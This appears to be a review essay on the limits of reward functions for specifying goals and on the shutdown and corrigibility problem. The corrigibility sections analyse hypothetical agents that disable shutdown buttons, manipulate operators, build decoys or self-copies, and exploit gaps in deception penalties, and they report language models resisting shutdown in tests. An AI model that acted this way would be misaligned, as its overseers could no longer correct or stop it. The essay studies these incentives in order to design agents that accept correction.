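Suppose the designer of a self-driving taxi has several objectives and gives each its own reward. Write Jᵢ(π) for the expected discounted total of the i-th reward under policy π. The designer then needs a rule for ranking policies by their scores J₁, …, Jₖ. Skalse and Abate's first theorem is that if any single reward reproduces the ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards,

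R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ.

A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's value under any reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If this value depends on the frequencies only through the scores, it must be a weighted sum of the scores. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about combining the utilities of different people.

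Many sensible rules for ranking policies aren't weighted sums of scores. Suppose a taxi serves two districts, and the designer ranks policies by the score of the worse-served one. Serving only the north gives scores of 10 and 0, serving only the south gives 0 and 10, and dividing the time between them gives 5 and 5. The designer's rule ranks the third policy first. Under a weighted sum, that policy gets 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is halfway between the other two totals, 10w₁ and 10w₂, so it can't score higher than both.

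This also rules out the full expected-utility model, but only if the designer averages each district's score over chance before taking the minimum. Suppose the taxi tosses a coin once and then serves only the district that wins. Each district's expected score is 5, so the minimum is 5. Serving only the north is worth 0 by the same rule, and so is serving only the south. Ranking the coin toss above these two equally good options violates independence, so no utility function fits this ranking, even one that depends on whole histories.

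The designer could instead find the worse score in each history and then average over histories. The coin toss is then worth 0, because one district goes without a taxi however the coin lands. This rule is a utility function over histories and satisfies all four axioms, so worst-case ranking breaks independence only for a designer who values giving both districts a fair chance for its own sake. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, call rules of this kind "inner" and rules that work on the averages "outer".

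A single reward number cannot specify some tasks that limit an average. Suppose the designer wants as many fares as possible, provided that the taxi uses at most 10 units of energy a day on average. A steady plan earns 5 fares with 10 units, a rushed plan earns 9 fares with 12 units, and idling earns and uses nothing. The steady plan is better because the rushed one breaks the limit. But if each plan is mixed half and half with idling, the steady mixture earns 2.5 fares with 5 units and the rushed mixture earns 4.5 fares with 6 units. Both are now within the limit, so the rushed mixture is better. This reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires the order of two plans to stay the same when each is mixed equally with the same third plan.

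The ranking of these plans also violates continuity. Idling is worse than the steady plan and better than the rushed one, so continuity requires some gamble between those two to be exactly as good as idling. No such gamble exists, because any chance of the rushed plan pushes the average over 10 units, and with no chance of it the taxi follows the steady plan, which is better than idling. Bowling and colleagues give their own example of a task with a limit that violates both axioms. The best policy can also look strange. With these three plans, the taxi does best by choosing at random each morning, rushing with probability 5/6 and idling otherwise, which averages 7.5 fares a day on exactly 10 units.

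*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar case about animals. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, so having several drives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis. The paper attributes the problem to the form of the drives, particularly those that set a minimum for the animal to meet. But here too, it matters where the minimum applies. If an animal needs enough food and enough water within its single life, a utility function over histories can assign 1 to lives in which it gets both and 0 to the rest.

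### Absolute priorities

An agent with lexicographic preferences gives one value absolute priority and uses the next only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of policies unless the lower-priority rewards are redundant. A lower-priority reward is redundant if, for example, it ranks policies in the same order as the first reward or in exactly the reverse order. A utility function over whole histories can't represent these preferences either, because they violate continuity.

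A large penalty can imitate a strict priority, but only within limits. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1,000 points for injuring someone and can earn up to 100 points a day for delivering parcels. A plan that raises the chance of an injury by 0.01 lowers the robot's expected score by 10 points, so it will accept that risk for 20 points' worth of extra deliveries. If the penalty is a million points, the robot will reject that plan but still accept a small enough risk for the same 20 points. To choose a large enough penalty for a particular environment, the designer has to know in advance how much reward is available there and how small the differences in risk between plans can be.

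Hausner's theorem represents such preferences with a list of utilities but doesn't determine the list's length. Shakerinava and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on lexicographic decision processes, identify a case in which two utilities are enough. Under their "Safety First" axiom, one unsafe outcome is so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. They also assume completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, and continuity among safe outcomes.

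Each safe outcome then has a utility of the form (0, u), and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). The robot compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. A guaranteed delivery worth 10 has a utility of (0, 10). A plan that injures someone with probability 0.1 and otherwise makes a delivery worth 50 has an expected utility of (−0.1, 45), so the robot chooses the guaranteed delivery. If both plans carried a 0.1 risk of injury, the robot would choose the more valuable delivery.

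For agents that act repeatedly, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness. Every event that neither is unsafe nor ends the sequence then has a reward r(e) and a multiplier γ(e), and the second number follows the rule

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ),

where τ is what comes after the event. The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that everything after the event is safe, so an injury tomorrow cancels the reward for today's parcel. For example, suppose the robot earns 5 today and follows the risky plan tomorrow. With a multiplier of 1, the second number is 0.9 × 5 + 45 = 49.5.

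Even without continuity, a finite environment with discounting still has a best policy that depends only on the current state, makes no random choices, and is best from every starting state. Tasks with limits on averages don't have these guarantees, as the taxi's random mornings illustrate. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and tasks with limits don't.

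The practical difficulty is that exact ties are rare. Two plans for a real robot almost never carry exactly the same risk of injury, so the value of the parcels would almost never matter. A robot that gave absolute priority to avoiding injury might never leave the depot, since every trip has some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that these may be uncommon. They mention an earlier algorithm that allows each objective some slack, which would get the robot out of the depot, but then safety no longer has absolute priority. (Some designs for agents that accept shutdown also rely on lexicographic priorities.)

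### A sure 5 or a half chance of 11

Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about caution. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises expected reward will take the gamble, because its expected reward is 5.5. Economists usually model caution with a utility function that gives each additional point less value than the one before, such as the square root. With this function, the certain 5 points have a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the 5 points.

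If the agent made only one choice, the designer could use √5 and √11 as the rewards. Over many steps this fails, because the square root applies to the total. Suppose the agent has already earned 100 points when it faces the same choice. The sure thing is now worth √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √111 + 0.5 × √100 ≈ 10.27, so it should gamble. The right choice depends on past earnings, which a reward based only on the current state and action can't reflect.

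The theorem generalises this. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted totals of two reward functions, with the same discount factor of at least 0.5. If G₁ and G₂ put all conceivable histories in the same order, then

G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b greater than 0.

The designer can therefore stretch or shift the total but can't replace it with its square root, its logarithm or any of the other functions usually used to model caution. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5. An agent can then mix two events in a pattern that produces any total between the totals from repeating either one forever, much as binary digits can write any number between 0 and 1. This makes so many histories available that putting them in the right order also fixes the distances between them. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary, but in practice the discount factor is usually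 at least 0.9.

A particular environment may allow only some of these histories. If it branches like a tree and the agent never returns to an earlier state, the current state determines the whole past, and the designer can build any transformation of the total into the reward. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would mean something different in another environment.

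This limit applies only to the reward model. The square root of the total is a utility function over histories, and it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Engineers can also specify the task with a reward if they add the running total to the state and, at each step, give the agent a reward equal to the increase in the total's square root. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses this kind of method under the name "stock augmentation".

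Some cautious goals satisfy Bowling and colleagues' five axioms. Suppose rewards are never negative, there is no discounting, and a total reward of G has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.1G). Past rewards then shrink all utility differences between later outcomes by the same proportion, so they never change which choice is best. A reward function can represent this goal if each event that originally had a reward of r gets its own discount factor, e^(−0.1r). Bowling and colleagues allow discount factors to vary this way, but the usual reward model uses a single discount factor for everything.

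The full model also fails to capture other kinds of caution. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its goal includes a large enough penalty for variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding the first reward to the state. This is enough to get the best policy, but the goal's ranking of all policies also violates the independence axiom.

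For example, suppose a policy's score is its average total minus four times the variance. A certain total of 1 scores 1. A coin toss between 1.5 and 2.5 has an average of 2 and a variance of 0.25, so it also scores 1. If a second coin chooses between these two options, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.375, so the score drops to 0. Independence requires it to stay at 1. Being unable to express this goal may not matter much, though, since it scores a certain 1 the same as a gamble that always gives at least 1.5.

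### What must remain possible

The third theorem concerns instructions like "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent must keep the option of going back but doesn't have to use it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term philosophers use for claims about what could or must happen.

Suppose the robot delivers to the storerooms of two buildings with identical floor plans. The storeroom door opens from both sides in one building and locks behind whoever enters in the other. The robot is in the same state and takes the same action in both buildings, but it breaks the instruction only where the door locks. A reward that depends only on the state and the action must be the same for both entries.

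Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly. But no single reward does so in every environment, unless the task doesn't depend on what is possible. To write the robot's reward, someone would have to list the rooms with no way back in each building, which is knowledge that a learning agent should make unnecessary.

Designers have good reasons to want modal instructions. If a simulation understates some danger, an agent that learned there only to avoid unsafe places may go right up to the edge of one in the real world, while an agent that learned to avoid places from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one keeps its distance. Several methods for preventing side effects also penalise an agent for reducing what remains possible.

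A utility function over histories of actions and observations doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that enters the storeroom and stays there without trying the door has the same history in both buildings. But an outcome in expected-utility theory can include facts that the agent never observes, so "in a storeroom that locks" and "in a storeroom that doesn't lock" can be different outcomes with different utilities.

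The theory can then also handle uncertainty about the door. Suppose making the delivery is worth 1, losing the way back is worth −10, and staying outside is worth 0. If the robot thinks the door locks with probability 0.05, going in is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it goes in. At a probability of 0.2, going in is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so it stays outside. This repair keeps all the axioms. It also seems less suspicious than adding regret to the outcomes in Allais's example, because anyone can check whether a door locks. The third theorem therefore shows that the reward model is inadequate, but it shows the same of the full model only if outcomes leave out facts about the environment.

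The agent still has to work out what it could have done. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns its main task and, at the same time, the value V of each state for an agent whose only goal is to return to the start. The agent then multiplies its main reward by tanh(V), which is 0 where there is no way back and close to 1 where returning is easy.

They haven't built or tested this method. They worry that an agent busy with its main task would explore too little to learn whether it could get back. A robot that wrongly believes the storeroom door opens from the inside would also walk in and expect its full reward. The method arguably doesn't cover the instruction never to enter a state where the agent couldn't receive feedback, because that instruction involves a second agent, who gives the feedback.

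### Richer languages for goals

Designers who find a single reward too limited can choose from many other ways of writing down a goal. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them, including ordinary rewards, by asking which rankings of policies each can express in every environment. They settled the question for all 289 ordered pairs. Three of the practical alternatives show the kinds of differences they found:

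- A reward machine is a reward with a small, fixed memory. It can remember whether the robot went out by the bridge or the ford, so it can express the owner's wish for a round trip by one route.
- Linear temporal logic uses a formula that is true or false of a whole history, such as "the robot never drops a parcel". It can sharply separate a robot that never drops one from a robot that drops one in a million, since the second will eventually fail if it runs forever. A reward machine can't, because its value changes only slightly when the policy does. But true and false are too coarse to put three policies in a strict order when nothing is random.
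- A long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only for a limited time. A robot that wrecks its first hundred parcels and then works perfectly gets a perfect score.

Each of these three can express a task that the other two can't. A utility function over whole histories can express every task that any of them can, but some tasks are still beyond it. For instance, it can't express the goal of giving some history at least a 50% chance while being indifferent to any increase beyond that.

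Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 languages is both expressive enough to dominate the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the results about expressiveness, but they only suspect that the most expressive languages are intractable in general, and they didn't study how hard each one is to optimise. Some of the proofs also use tricks that no engineer could use, such as encoding an entire infinite history in the digits of a single real number, which a computer can't store exactly. And they compare the languages only by how they rank policies that depend only on the current state, so some of the results don't carry over to agents with memory.

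More expressive power is also valuable only to someone who wants the goals it adds. In an environment with finitely many possible histories, any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that a utility function over histories can't express must violate continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues therefore wonder how much someone who accepts both axioms would gain by going beyond such utility functions. A designer who wants fair chances for two districts, or absolute priority for safety, has a reason to reject one of the axioms.

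*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that, for much of their history, rewards have been used more because they are easy to compute with than because of what they can express. Engineers who train an AI system on people's judgements usually fit a single reward function to them, and the convenience of doing so can hide the assumption that some such function captures what people want. If people care about keeping options open, or refuse to trade any safety for any gain in speed, better data won't make that assumption true. Algorithms already exist for lexicographic goals, for tasks with limits, and for some cautious and modal tasks. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse an agent does if its designers approximate such a goal with a single reward.

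## Whether a utility maximiser can accept shutdown and correction

Designers who give an agent the wrong goal will want to switch it off and correct it. An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to prevent this, because it expects to achieve less of its current goal if it is switched off or given a different one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with correction anyway. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and builds other agents only if they are corrigible too.

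To study the problem in miniature, Soares and colleagues imagine an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make others press it.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
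- Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Researchers who study the shutdown problem focus on shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction, and a theory that can't explain how an agent could accept it is unlikely to explain how the agent could accept other kinds. They don't expect anyone to control advanced AI with a literal button.

### What to pay an agent for shutting down

Suppose that a finished task is worth 10 to an agent and shutdown is worth 0. The operators will press a shutdown button with probability 0.2, and the agent can disable the button first, which lowers its utility by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the button, it is certain to finish and gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it chooses to disable it. It doesn't need to fear shutdown or value its own existence to do this. The forum post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*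 stresses that results like this follow from ordinary expected-utility reasoning, not from anything special about shutdown.

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a utility of 10 for shutting down when someone presses the button, the same as for finishing the task. The agent then gets 10 if it leaves the button alone, whatever the operators do, and 9 if it disables the button, so it leaves the button alone. However, it has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire to the button is fraying and repairing it reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent gets 9.9 by repairing the wire and 10 by letting it break and finishing the task.

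Setting the utility of shutdown at 12 is worse, because it gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, but an agent that can reach the button gets 12 by pressing it. If it can't reach the button but can give up 1 unit of utility to make the operators press it, for example by frightening them, it gets 11, which is still more than 10.4.

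Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defend building agents that want to shut down. They argue that if such an agent escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone, and this would warn its developers that it had become capable of escaping. They accept that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem isn't so serious.

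The compensation doesn't have to be exactly right if tampering loses the agent enough utility. If disabling the button or making someone press it would each lose the agent 1 unit of utility, any compensation between 5 and 11.25 makes it leave the button alone. If the loss is only 0.1, the compensation must be between 9.5 and 10.125. A more capable agent will probably lose less utility by tampering, so its designers will have to set the compensation more precisely.

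### Utility indifference

A fixed reward for shutdown also goes out of date. If the agent discovers that the finished task will be worth 20, a reward of 10 is no longer enough, because leaving the button alone is now worth 18 and disabling it is worth 19.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already considered how to avoid such incentives. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator, unless it was somehow indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent has an ordinary utility function U_N and a second function U_S that rewards a proper shutdown. If someone presses the button, the agent's utility is

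U_S + E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where both averages depend on what the agent did beforehand. The first correction compensates the agent for what it would have expected without the press, and the second removes what it expects to get from shutting down. On average it therefore gets the same either way, and will pay nothing to make a press more or less likely. Once someone has pressed the button, the corrections are fixed and the agent maximises U_S.

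This solves the lucky discovery problem but not the frayed wire problem. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on command would take a little extra work. Even if U_S assigns very low utility to outcomes where the machines keep running, the second correction cancels the expected loss, so the agent won't do the extra work. Carey and Everitt (2023) likewise find in *Human Control* that an agent with utility indifference may have no incentive to preserve the equipment used to shut it down.

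The agent may also try to manage the news by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent that average even when it shuts down, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it could take wild gambles and arrange to shut down whenever they fail.

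Soares and colleagues think it may be possible to fix this by asking what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of averaging over the cases in which nobody does. They find the building site case harder to fix. Before anyone presses the button, an agent can't both act exactly as its ordinary goal recommends and make sacrifices to keep the button working, so someone has to decide how much it should sacrifice.

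### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues examined particular ways of combining two utility functions. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, which needn't maximise expected utility.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. The theorem states that an agent that would rather continue will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that would rather shut down will reliably try to cause one. The proof makes six assumptions:

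- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It looks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between lotteries that it finds equally good.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

This theorem might not apply to an agent that has no preference between shutting down and continuing. The second theorem shows that an agent can rarely be indifferent in this way if its preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and for each length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three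 facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short life to two in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six pairs, and in at least 30 it will care about when it shuts down.

The third theorem shows why the time and energy that tampering usually takes may not deter a patient agent. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent to an extra day without discoveries before shutdown. It then prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow before shutting down to discovering 50 facts today and then shutting down. It will therefore give up today's 50 facts to stay on for another day. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent without patience isn't much use. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on what other options are available,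 and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down.

The second theorem applies to any agent that fits the full expected-utility model, because such an agent has complete and transitive preferences. The first theorem doesn't apply if the agent cares about tampering, which is possible because its utility may depend on its own actions.

Thornley doubts that training agents to dislike tampering would be reliable. An agent might learn only not to block people's way to the shutdown button. It could still mislead them, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Or it might dislike tampering in general, but too weakly to resist some unprecedented opportunity. Nobody has a simple formula for what counts as manipulation, and developers can't yet inspect an AI system to confirm that it has learned the general idea. These are serious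 reasons not to rely on such training, but they don't count against expected utility.

### A no-go proposition

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result that sounds more sweeping. In a certain class of environments, no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions. These environments contain three special elements:

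- an "off" action, after which the reward is 0 forever
- a "rewire" action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward
- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that still earn a positive reward.

An agent that expects any positive reward from continuing won't choose "off", because "off" is worth 0. If the largest ordinary reward is 1, rewiring gives a constant reward of 3 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9, then rewiring is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, whereas ordinary work is worth at most 10. If the only route to some large reward passes through a catastrophe, the agent will take that route.

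The assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. They fix the reward for shutdown at 0, which excludes even the reward of 10 in the example above, and they make rewiring better than any honest work. Nayebi extends the proof to environments that depend on the whole history, but the agent still maximises a sum of rewards with these properties. A utility function over histories could instead assign a very low utility to every history in which the agent rewires itself.

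Nayebi's own remedy is a function of this kind. It is a weighted sum of five utilities, for waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Because the weights are finite, the sum is an ordinary utility function, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. For example, if the task's utility is between −1 and 1 and any irreversible effect lowers the fourth utility by at least 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet the paper's requirements. Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within those limits.

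The guarantee is weaker over many rounds, because breaking a rule once might improve every later round. Raising the weight on deference doesn't solve this if the discount factor is 0.5 or more, since it also raises the value of deference in later rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, all later rounds together can count for nine times as much as the present one. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards in such cases. The proof also assumes that any agent the original agent builds inherits all five utilities.

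A corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial. Suppose a plan would do people 2 units of harm and shutting down would do them 1. If the overseer approves every plan without reviewing it, a perfectly corrigible agent will carry out the plan.

### Deferring out of uncertainty

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to want human oversight. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the off-switch game, in which a robot wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose a plan and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

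Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the plan is good and will allow it only if it is, letting the human decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot lets the human decide because it learns from the decision whether the plan is good.

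This incentive depends on how reliable the human is and how uncertain the robot is. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot acts without asking if the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the robot becomes 95% sure that its plan is good, it will ask only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that learns quickly may therefore soon stop deferring to the human.

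*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves similar results for a robot that learns from a human's stated preferences. If the human is fully rational, the robot always remains under supervision. If the human makes mistakes, the robot remains under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants. The paper also identifies a problem with demanding complete preferences from people. Someone who has to choose between two answers that she can't compare may choose differently on different days. The robot will interpret this as irrationality, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

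*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even perfect rationality isn't enough if the robot and its operator have different information. Suppose the delivery robot can measure the depth of the river but can't report it, and its operator can see whether a storm is coming. Wading is worth 10, except in deep water during a storm, when it is worth −10. Not wading is worth 0. All four combinations of depth and weather are equally likely.

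If the robot always asks, the operator can't tell how deep the water is. The operator allows the crossing in clear weather, but in a storm the payoffs for the two depths average 0, so the overall average is 5. If the robot wades through shallow water without asking, the operator knows that a request means deep water and refuses only in a storm, which raises the average to 7.5. Under the best plan for both of them, the robot acts without asking half the time. Garber and colleagues also find that measures that seem likely to make the robot defer more can make it defer less.

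The most serious problem is that the robot must already know whose wishes count and how to learn them. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what produces that satisfaction. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Hudson (2026) similarly objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch game assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

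### Having no preference about the length of life

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. He uses "preference" to mean only a reliable choice, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

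Together with some further conditions, this makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It behaves like a person who is certain they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment. The agent that could disable its button by giving up 1 therefore doesn't do so, because disabling it is worse whether its life is short or long. In a short life it would lose 1 for nothing, and in a long life it would get 9 instead of 10.

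The same reasoning applies to an agent that only wants to make paperclips, so developers don't have to get the rest of its goal right. Thornley suggests giving agents less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, in an environment where they can't remember their earlier choices. He and his co-authors found that this worked in some simple agents.

The frayed wire is still a problem, since a repair would leave the agent worse off at every length. Thornley deliberately limits the proposal to accepting shutdown, leaving out the other parts of corrigibility. Hudson adds that an agent ignoring how likely each length is may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

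The proposal may also make agents less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in this way to collect coins in small simulated worlds. Suppose a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button that delays the end. An ordinary agent presses the button if that lets it collect more coins, but an agent with no preference between the two lengths presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

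Thorstad compares this reasoning with a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off keeping the money. The argument ignores that paying affects whether you go to jail. An agent that reasons this way won't resist shutdown, but it also won't value the extra good it could do by working longer when nobody objects.

### Putting the instruction first

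*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead drops the continuity axiom. It first assumes that a human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. Utility is then the sum of a task part and a shutdown part. The shutdown part always favours the same option, either shutting down or staying on, so the robot will prefer that option regardless of what the human says.

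The paper therefore makes shutting down better if the human says "shut down" and staying on better if she says "stay on". It also gives obedience absolute priority over the task, so no task is valuable enough to justify evading an instruction.

In the earlier example, an agent with this priority compares options first by the probability that it obeys and then by task score. Leaving the button alone scores (1, 8). Disabling it scores (0.8, 9), because the agent would then disobey whenever someone pressed the button. The agent therefore leaves the button alone. It also repairs the wire, which utility indifference couldn't make it do. But it will give up any amount of task score to make obedience slightly more likely. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

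Prioritising obedience isn't enough to prevent manipulation. If the agent can spend 1 on persuading the operators not to press the button, it never disobeys and always finishes the task. That option scores (1, 9), which beats (1, 8). To prevent this, the designers have to give honesty the same priority as obedience and define what counts as manipulation.

The priority can also be finite. Suppose obedience is worth w and the agent adds this to the value of the task. Leaving the button alone is worth w + 8 and disabling it is worth 0.8w + 9, so the agent leaves it alone if w is greater than 5. But a finite value works only within limits, as with the delivery robot's penalty for injuring someone.

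### Rewriting the goal

Hudson's method changes almost any goal into one that accepts correction. The designers first give the agent a way to refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. They then work out each action's value under the original goal, assuming the agent refuses all updates. Finally, they give the agent a reward equal to that value as soon as it chooses the action, plus a small bonus if it agrees to accept updates. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.

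Using the same numbers, finishing the task directly while refusing updates is worth 10 under the original goal, and accepting them lowers this to 8. Disabling the button first is worth 9. Under the new goal, with a bonus of 0.5, the options are worth:

| Action | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the task | 10 | 10.5 |
| Disable the button first | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent goes straight to the task and shuts down if someone asks it to. It gains nothing by surviving, because it has already received its reward. The bonus doesn't have to match the value of the task, so this approach avoids the need for precise balancing that made fixed payments fail.

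Hudson proves that an agent with the new, corrigible goal performs the same as one with the original goal until someone requests an update, provided that the environment treats the two agents alike. If updates never change the agent's goal, no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard.

He also tested the method in simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to disable an unauthorised source of shutdown signals and obey an authorised one. The new goal usually produced this behaviour, while ordinary training, extra rewards for accepting updates and forced acceptance almost never did. In another, an agent picked ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large reward for updates worked about as well as the new goal overall, but it often made the agent pass by ripe fruit to get itself corrected.

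The method gives an agent no reason to avoid an action that blocks updates without lowering its utility. It also gives an agent that could refuse updates anyway no reason to repair the frayed wire, because the repair lowers utility by 0.1. Repairing the wire and accepting updates is worth 10.4, compared with 10.5 without the repair. Hudson extends the method to agents that build other agents, but the extension requires a list of the actions that would create an agent that resists correction. The method also doesn't prevent damage that the agent does before anyone asks it to stop.

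Hudson also proves that if an agent has a rich enough choice of actions and lets people interrupt it partway through one, its goal must depend only on the current state and the action, not on what happens next. Predictions about the future can still affect an action's score, but the actual outcome can't. Such an agent still maximises expected utility, like the program that gets a point for copying another trader's legal trades, whatever profit they bring.

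### Whether a request changes what the agent wants

Thorstad thinks these solutions may address a problem that researchers haven't shown to exist, at least where the danger is an existential catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it than keep it if Thorstad asks him to. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, and Thorstad argues that a request could change those preferences in two ways.

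First, an agent that learns that people urgently want to stop it should take this as evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish between tampering with a button that nobody has mentioned and tampering with one after someone has asked it to shut down, so it violates Thornley's assumption that tampering in itself makes no difference. Thorstad accepts that training may not produce agents that always do what people want, but he thinks it is a big step from there to agents that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

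Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish this step, but his reply assumes that the agent cares about what the request is evidence of. If the agent in the example values only its finished task, a request doesn't make the task worth less than 10, so the agent still prefers to disable the button. It can also disable the button on Monday to prevent a request on Tuesday. Thorstad's definition of the problem requires that agents not prevent requests, and a preference that changes only when a request arrives can't ensure that.

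The disagreement is therefore largely about what training makes agents care about. As Thorstad reports, some language models have resisted shutdown in some tests, though clearer instructions often reduce or eliminate the resistance.

### Which utility functions allow correction

The full expected-utility model can represent corrigible behaviour. Shah's construction gives a utility function for any policy that satisfies Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility, and the policy maximises that function, so no theorem can show that every utility maximiser resists correction.

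The results rule out most of the utility functions a designer would naturally write. If an agent's utility depends on the finished task, and perhaps on whether the agent shuts down, but not on how either comes about, the agent will usually have a reason to tamper with its shutdown button. Designers can avoid this only by making its utility depend on things like whether it deceived its operators, or by rewarding it for choices instead of results.

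A utility function that only lists the right action for every situation doesn't help someone who doesn't already know those actions. Nayebi's and Hudson's functions are more informative, because a few general terms determine how the agent behaves in many situations. But someone else still has to define an honest message, an irreversible effect or an authorised request. Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception and manipulation would be enough, because an agent that would benefit from deceiving people has a reason to look for a way to do it that the definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a bread-burning toaster with a cooling element that counteracts the heating coil.

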